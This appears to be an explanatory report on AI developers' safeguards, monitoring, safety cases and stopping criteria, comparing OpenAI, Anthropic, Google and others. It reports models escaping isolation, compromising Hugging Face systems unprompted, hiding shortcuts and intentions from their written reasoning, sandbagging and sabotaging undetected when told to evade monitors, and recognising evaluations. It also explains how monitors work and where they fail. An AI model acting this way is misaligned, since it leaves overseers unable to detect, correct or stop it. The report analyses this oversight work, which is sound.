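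The emphasis changes from stage to stage. The table draws on the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by a Japanese news site.

| Stage | Main protections | With figures | Described without figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation, monitoring | Monitoring of all frontier-model activity; a 35-second limit for stopping output; the timeline of one breach | Results of attacks on the isolation; missed and false alarms |
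| Internal deployment | Alignment, filters, monitoring | Monitoring of all frontier-model activity | Results of alignment tests; missed and false alarms |
| Public release | Alignment, filters, investigation afterwards | None | Results of outside tests; how much misuse investigators find or miss |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It runs models in restricted environments inside virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This is a sensible test, since the attackers are as capable as the models being contained. Readers would learn more if OpenAI also published how many escape attempts the models had made and how many had succeeded.

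OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the most precise figure, describing a central emergency stop that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job that runs a model, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. Output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

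The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the model, so the limit excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision. On 20 September, an agent in training got around part of the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. A reader would want to know how much of that time staff spent deciding and how much they spent carrying out the decision, because Control Room can shorten only the latter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, said the company expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If that rule applied here, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

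OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That should remove most of the delay, but it makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one interrupts legitimate research. According to the August document, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. As in the arrangement where filters A and B must both flag a request, the investigators can dismiss false alarms but can't catch an event that the detectors missed. The detectors' miss rate therefore matters most, but OpenAI describes their design in much more detail than their accuracy.

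OpenAI reported that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company had not said what share of its total computing this was. The figure is evidence that OpenAI takes monitoring seriously, but monitoring that uses this much computing can still miss things.

OpenAI tests a model's alignment before letting employees use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

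At public release, OpenAI adds automated attacks on the safeguards and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. Afterwards, AI agents and human reviewers look for users trying to mount cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy the model. They can connect evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time can't do. OpenAI publishes test results in its system cards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on threat models and safeguards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate tests for attempts to talk a model out of its rules, for hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, and for requests from users under 18. Separate results are more useful than a single robustness score because readers such as parents and banks have different worries.

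OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group of company leaders also recommends which safeguards a model needs, so it may have to decide whether to publicise the failure of a measure it had recommended. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed a firmer rule, a law requiring developers to show that they have effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Developers would also have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had bypassed, if the models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information.

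### Safeguards that weaken, and safeguards that can't be recalled

Training a model can weaken a safeguard even when the safeguard itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. Training can change whether a model writes this down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

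The model had become harder to monitor, since it now left more than a third of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, compared with about a ninth before. But anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The disclosure is valuable because Google explained its own mistake and reported both figures, including the unfavourable one. It also shows that an entry for a monitor needs a date and the name of the model version, because a test on last month's version may no longer hold.

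The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to build in protection before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, which is still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

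Moonshot could truthfully say that the model now fails 19 percent of the test's tasks, twice the earlier 9.5 percent. A critic could also truthfully say that it still completes four in five, and that the measure reversed only about a sixth of the increase since the previous model. Readers can make both calculations because The Next Web gave all three scores. The predecessor's score is especially important because, without it, the nine-point drop might suggest that the new model is less dangerous than the old one.

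The 81 percent also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material, so a full entry would include a second score after testers had tried that. It would also report how much less useful the removal made the model for honest users, for example in finding security flaws in their own code.

Outside tests had already given reason to doubt Moonshot's other safeguards. British and American government institutes jointly evaluated the earlier model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped the testers develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without resistance. It was much less capable at these tasks than the leading American models, which limited the harm it could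 do. The same weakness in safeguards would matter more in its successor, which is far more capable.

That finding is also a good model for publishing the results of adversarial tests. It is specific enough for a product maker to act on but does not give attackers a method. Companies could safely add how many people attacked a safeguard, for how long, what share of attempts succeeded, how serious the worst result was, and whether the fix held when the testers tried again, while keeping the successful prompts private.

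### Safety cases

In a safety case, the company has to argue that its safeguards are enough, whereas a list of safeguards, even with good figures, leaves the reader to work that out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company states a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

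OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI had paused training of its own most capable models after the breach eight days earlier, and training was still paused when the paper was published. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

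A simple case for a training run might start from the claim that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

1. The model can't reach outside systems. The evidence is a record of failed attempts to break the isolation.
2. If it does reach them, monitors will notice within 15 minutes. The evidence comes from staged breaches.
3. Staff will then stop it before it does serious harm. The evidence comes from drills and the 35-second limit.

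The September breach would have disproved claim 1 and given some support to claim 2. How it affects claim 3 depends on what a model could do in two and a half hours. Asking a chatbot some questions is harmless, but a model that is good at hacking might need only minutes to steal passwords. The case is therefore missing an estimate of how much damage the model could do before someone stops it. That gap is much easier to spot in an argument laid out step by step than in twenty pages about sandboxes and classifiers.

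This is also why investigations belong in OpenAI's guidelines. Each incident is new evidence for or against a particular claim, and the company should revise the case accordingly. The setting, which Feakins and colleagues include in their definition, also matters. The case above depends on isolation, so the company needs a new one once employees give the same model access to the internet.

The main danger is that a company decides to go ahead and then writes a safety case to justify the decision. This happened with a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they missed serious dangers. AI developers lack even that record. They can guard against the same mistake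 by publishing the evidence against each claim and asking people outside the company to look for more. OpenAI has made a start on outside review with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which four outside organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

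## Stating in advance when a system will be restricted or stopped

A safety case explains why a company thinks it can go ahead. Readers also need to know what would make the company restrict or stop the system, and the company should decide this before it sees a bad result. By that point, customers may depend on the product or a launch may be a week away, which makes it tempting to dismiss the result as a fluke.

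### The parts of a stopping criterion

The pharmacy chain's criterion for its dosage chatbot was short: if more than 0.1 percent of a sample of answers are dangerous, turn off dosage answers until the chain finds the cause. This leaves a lot open. The chain could check 50 answers or 5,000, nobody in particular has to act, and finding the cause of a problem doesn't fix it. A fuller version might read:

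> Every month, pharmacists check a random sample of 3,000 dosage answers. If the 95 percent upper bound on the share of dangerous answers exceeds 0.1 percent, the chief pharmacist turns off dosage answers within an hour. The same day, the chain warns the customers who received dangerous answers. It tells the model's developer within three days. Dosage answers return only after a corrected version passes the same test on 3,000 new questions.

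This version specifies what the chain measures, what level triggers action, who decides, what that person does and how quickly, whom the chain tells, and what it must show before the feature returns. A reader can check each part, and a journalist or regulator could later find out whether the chain followed it.

Who decides matters because suspending a feature costs money, and a chief pharmacist who answers for patient safety will probably read a borderline result differently from a head of sales. A condition for restoring the feature is easy to forget, but without one a suspension can end just because people have stopped paying attention.

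How soon the chain responds to a failure depends more on how often it checks the chatbot's answers than on how quickly it can turn the feature off. If the filter failed completely, the chatbot would give customers about 200 dangerous answers a month, and most of them could go out before the monthly check. If pharmacists instead checked 750 answers each week, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer in the first check, after about 50 had gone out. The chain could inspect the filter if a weekly check found even one dangerous answer, and use the monthly test to decide whether to suspend the feature.

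### How much testing a limit needs

The pharmacy's criterion uses an upper bound because a sample can, by chance, contain a smaller share of dangerous answers than the system produces overall. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* are safe, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. When some are dangerous, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5 percent.

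| Dangerous answers found | Answers checked | Observed rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | Just under 0.1% | Keep the feature on |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.033% | About 0.16% | Suspend |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.067% | About 0.21% | Suspend |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | About 1% | Suspend |
| 12 | 20,000 | 0.06% | About 0.097% | Keep the feature on |

With two dangerous answers in 3,000, the observed rate is below the limit, but the true rate could easily be twice the limit, so the chain suspends the feature. A sample of 300 with no dangerous answers looks better but is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that gave dangerous answers 0.2 percent of the time would still produce that result more than half the time. A company that reports "no failures in testing" without the number of tests therefore tells readers very little.

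The criterion would also often suspend an acceptable feature. The pharmacy expects 20 dangerous answers in 50,000, a rate of 0.04 percent, which is well within its limit. But a sample of 3,000 would contain no dangerous answers only about 30 percent of the time, so the chain would suspend the feature in seven months out of ten. With a sample of 20,000, the chain could allow up to 12 dangerous answers, and the feature would pass about 94 percent of the time. At a minute per answer, the larger sample takes 333 hours of pharmacists' time instead of 50. The chain should choose the sample size before it adopts the limit, because it will soon abandon a rule that raises false alarms most months.

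Repeated testing can defeat the rule. A feature exactly at the limit passes the 3,000-answer test one time in twenty, so if the chain could keep testing until it got a clean sample, it would have a 64 percent chance of passing within 20 attempts. The criterion should limit the number of retests or count all the results together. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacists choose answers at random from real use and grade them correctly. If staff write the test questions themselves, the bound applies only to questions like those.

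Using the upper bound means that the company has to show that the feature is safe, and uncertainty makes this harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes a similar approach to dangerous abilities. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

Developers cannot wait for several catastrophes before acting, as they can with failures counted in a sample. They instead use capability thresholds, which are meant to trigger action while the harm is still only possible. Because the harm has not yet happened, these thresholds are harder to set than a limit on counted failures and much easier to dispute.

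### From limiting one user to shutting down a model

Turning off dosage answers is one of many possible responses. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity to describe what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They sort the options into five kinds:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking a person or a group
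- limits on frequency, such as a maximum number of outputs per hour
- restrictions on abilities or features, such as filtering outputs or reducing how much text the model can take in at once
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

A developer can combine restrictions short of a shutdown. Filtering suits a model that reveals dangerous biological designs, for example, while an hourly limit on use slows down someone mass-producing disinformation. These smaller measures make it easier to act early, because a company whose only options are doing nothing and shutting everything down will probably wait too long.

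The process has four stages. The developer first prepares by identifying threats, setting triggers, deciding who has authority, and arranging alternatives for customers who might lose service. It then monitors the model and restricts it when necessary. Afterwards, it repairs the model, restores service, and updates its plans based on what it learned.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some users use them to try to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents try to obtain trade secrets about computer chips. The company learns about the political campaign from journalists. Its security team already has a plan for users who extend a model's abilities in dangerous ways, so it restores the old hourly limit for everyone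 except approved customers such as emergency services. It also informs customers, government agencies and other developers. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding further restrictions and tracking, it lifts the limit.

The danger came from a commercial decision about request limits, which a company might not think of as a safety decision. The model hadn't changed, so a good criterion needs triggers for changes in how people can use a model, as well as for new models. The invented company also did well to exempt emergency services, since cutting them off could have caused more harm than the attackers did.

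Customers' dependence on a model is one of the main obstacles to restricting it. A developer that does so may lose revenue, lose customers to competitors, damage its reputation or face lawsuits. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, so that customers know it may happen and can arrange a fallback.

They exclude open-source models from their framework because these restrictions are largely unenforceable once the weights are out. The developer of such a model fully controls only the decision to release the weights, so its criterion for release has to cover everything people might do with the model for years afterwards, including training it further and connecting it to tools that don't exist yet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses this by suggesting that testers train a model further on dangerous tasks if the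 company plans to release the weights. A developer could also offer the model through its own service for a few months first, while it can still withdraw it, and publish in advance which findings from that period would lead it to keep the weights private.

### What the largest developers have promised

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to publish a framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain what they would do if a model reached those thresholds. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. This commitment had no exception for what competitors might do, but it was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

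The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI fill in the parts of a stopping criterion to different degrees.

| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Abilities relevant to its four threats, and how its safeguards compare with competitors' | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Level that triggers a delay | A model that can automate AI research, in some competitive situations | "High" before release, "Critical" during development |
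| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| What they do | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Withhold the model, or "halt further development" |
| How fast | No deadline | No deadline, but a fast track for urgent reviews |
| Whom they tell | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff, and the public through risk reports | The public, through results for major releases |
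| What they must show before going on | "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or that rivals have caught up | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates unprecedented ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives real help to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without people.

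The two companies define their thresholds for AI research differently, and the definitions matter a great deal. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), because two years' progress would happen in one. Each company also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do the work of its researchers.

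In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the pace threshold crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend doesn't suggest. This position is coherent, but it means that AI could do a large share of Anthropic's research without crossing this threshold, as long as other sources of progress declined at the same rate.

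At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend holding a model back, but under the company's framework it cannot "filibuster", and company leaders can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. In its progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision before it goes to the board and the Trust. Both companies therefore leave the first decision to an executive who is also responsible for revenue, but OpenAI's framework gives its board a clearer power to overrule that executive.

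Google DeepMind relies on the "Critical Capability Levels" that appear in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The September 2025 version of its framework allows external release of a model that has reached one of these levels only after an internal governance body finds the safety case "adequate". This is a sensible default, because the model stays unreleased until someone approves it. But outsiders can't predict the decision without knowing what counts as adequate.

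None of these criteria covers most everyday harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that gave many people bad medical advice, one at a time, might meet neither threshold. The companies do restrict products for such reasons, but readers can't predict from the frameworks when they will.

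OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is clearer about when the company won't release a model than about when it would withdraw one. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it documents why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Those conditions would make a good list of stopping criteria for each model, but OpenAI does not specifically commit to publishing them. For models under EU law, the framework commits OpenAI to reassessing the risk and updating its report on the model if it later has reason to think that the justification has been materially undermined.

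### OpenAI's halt rule and the unpublished rewrite

The Critical level was hypothetical until 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified a safeguards standard for it, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. That month, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faulted the company for not having worked out its response to Critical abilities and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

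On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then, OpenAI had paused work on its model Astra, which it suspected had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

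OpenAI made that designation under the existing framework, apparently before completing the update it had expected to come first. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published the new version. *Path to Astra* describes safeguards for Critical abilities, but it is a post about one model, so it commits the company to less than a standing policy that would also apply to the next model.

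The episode also exposes a weakness in the wording. The halt lasts until OpenAI itself has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. A separate rule requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI judges that too. Outsiders could much more easily check whether ending a halt was justified if OpenAI had published the standard before it had a model that needed to meet it.

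### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), by a team from the non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The SaferAI team published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with the relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

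The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and how they govern the process. The conditions for stopping fall under analysis. A company should state how much risk it will tolerate, then pair each warning sign with a required level of protection. If a warning sign appears and the company can't provide that protection, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

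Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved greatly by copying their competitors. They would have gained least in risk analysis, the part that includes the commitment to pause. The median there was 17 percent, and combining everyone's best practices would have raised it only to 39 percent, the lowest combined score of the four parts. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

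In a count also from December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks, which sounds more encouraging. Stelling and colleagues help explain the difference. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. A framework can therefore contain a halting condition and still leave the company free to continue.

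These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Scoring also involves judgement, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for a young field. But vague wording is a defect in a disclosure even if the company behaves well, because readers have to make plans before they can see how it behaves.

Anthropic's score is out of date because the company replaced its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. It might gain points today for its risk reports and lose some on its commitment to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still appears to be in force, pending the rewrite.

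Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and warned that outsiders struggle to recognise this without a record of changes. Anthropic keeps such a record, and it is often informative. The February rewrite was the most important change the company had made, but its entry in the record consists of two sentences and a link to an explanation elsewhere.

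### Whether a company should promise to stop alone

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of its own 2024 summary. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain certain protections on its own, such as those against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The stricter standards are among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

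Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and others don't, the careless ones set the pace of development. Whether that makes a pause harmful depends on how the others respond. Suppose a careful developer adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one adds 3 percent, for a total of about 4 percent. If the careful developer stops, the world is safer unless the other company's risk rises from 3 to more than 4 percent, perhaps because it no longer has a safer rival to match or that rival's safety research to use. This is possible, but Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate the increase, though its argument depends on it.

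Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz see a broken promise. Anthropic had competitors when it made the original commitment, and people who relied on it could reasonably have assumed it was meant for exactly those situations where stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic also concedes that the scenario it fears "has not yet arisen". In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so early, and saying so openly is far better than quietly ignoring the promise during a crisis. But people who took a job or supported the company because of the promise can't undo those decisions. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which Anthropic signed.

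The remaining parts of the promise to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. Most of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
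| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

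The table doesn't cover a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. This is the case Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, but the company doesn't promise to delay in it. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, a possibility it made explicit in an April revision.

The pharmacy's criterion also covers doubt, because the pharmacy turns the feature off if it can't tell whether its chatbot is safe enough. But neither of Anthropic's promises to delay takes effect if Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so this could be the usual outcome.

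OpenAI has kept more of a promise to act alone. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that the company "will slow or stop" systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. But its framework also has an exception. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

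This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it depends on an actual release, which outsiders can observe, whereas Anthropic's promises depend partly on forecasts of what competitors will soon build. But if the other company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the requirement to remain more protective. The main protection is then OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk won't rise, which is a claim about marginal risk.

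Both companies say shared rules would solve the problem better. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org, OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model.

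OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely ones, so a lower value is better. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, and comparing two models is fairly easy if both are tested on the same unseen text and the calculation accounts for how each divides text into fragments. But perplexity is an indirect sign of danger, because training by trial and reward can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary prose.

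*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first draft, but the draft does lack most of what the pharmacy's criterion contains. OpenAI has suggested something to measure but has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that an agreement would also need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Until companies agree on those points, a developer can accept the principle and continue as before.

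## How companies have explained holding back or withdrawing models

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025. In these cases, readers can compare what the companies had promised with what they did and what they told the public about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target.

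eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, which may be why it missed the intrusion.

The company then stopped several kinds of work, for overlapping reasons.

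| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | One workload at a time, under new controls | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models | After two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Work on the unreleased model Astra that fell short of new security requirements | One workload at a time, with many still on hold on 18 August | A possible "Critical" rating in cybersecurity |
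| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | One large run restarted on 28 August | Both |

No published criterion required the first two pauses. The halt rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework has no rule for a less capable model that escapes from a test.

The third pause did follow a published rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

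However, OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. It halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, not all further development. It may have reasonably regarded those requirements as the safeguards the rule asks for, but it was still defining them during the weeks when it was deciding which work could continue.

The public explanation also blurred the two causes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The statements may be compatible, since the first was about the safeguards and the second was about the pause. But a company that stops several things at once should publish something like the table above, so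 that readers don't have to gather the information from three announcements.

### Astra's rating and release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

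*Path to Astra* includes enough evidence to show why OpenAI chose this rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control. These examples cover fewer systems than the "many" in the first condition, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the stricter rating despite some doubt.

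OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both from people who misuse the model and from the model acting without permission. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It has further filters for requests that the model does not refuse. It also initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

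OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions using the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is striking, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests. If there were only 30, Astra's true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after it first suspected a Critical rating. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI planned to offer it to paying customers and developers within days. The company had warned them that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running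 through a product maker's software stops, so product makers need to know this before they build on the model.

On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

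That answer depends on the alignment tests, and the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test, and that can also keep its intentions out of its reasoning, could defeat both of these protections. The same problem affects another OpenAI figure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of that drop could be because the monitors detected less of it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the information on which this objection is based.

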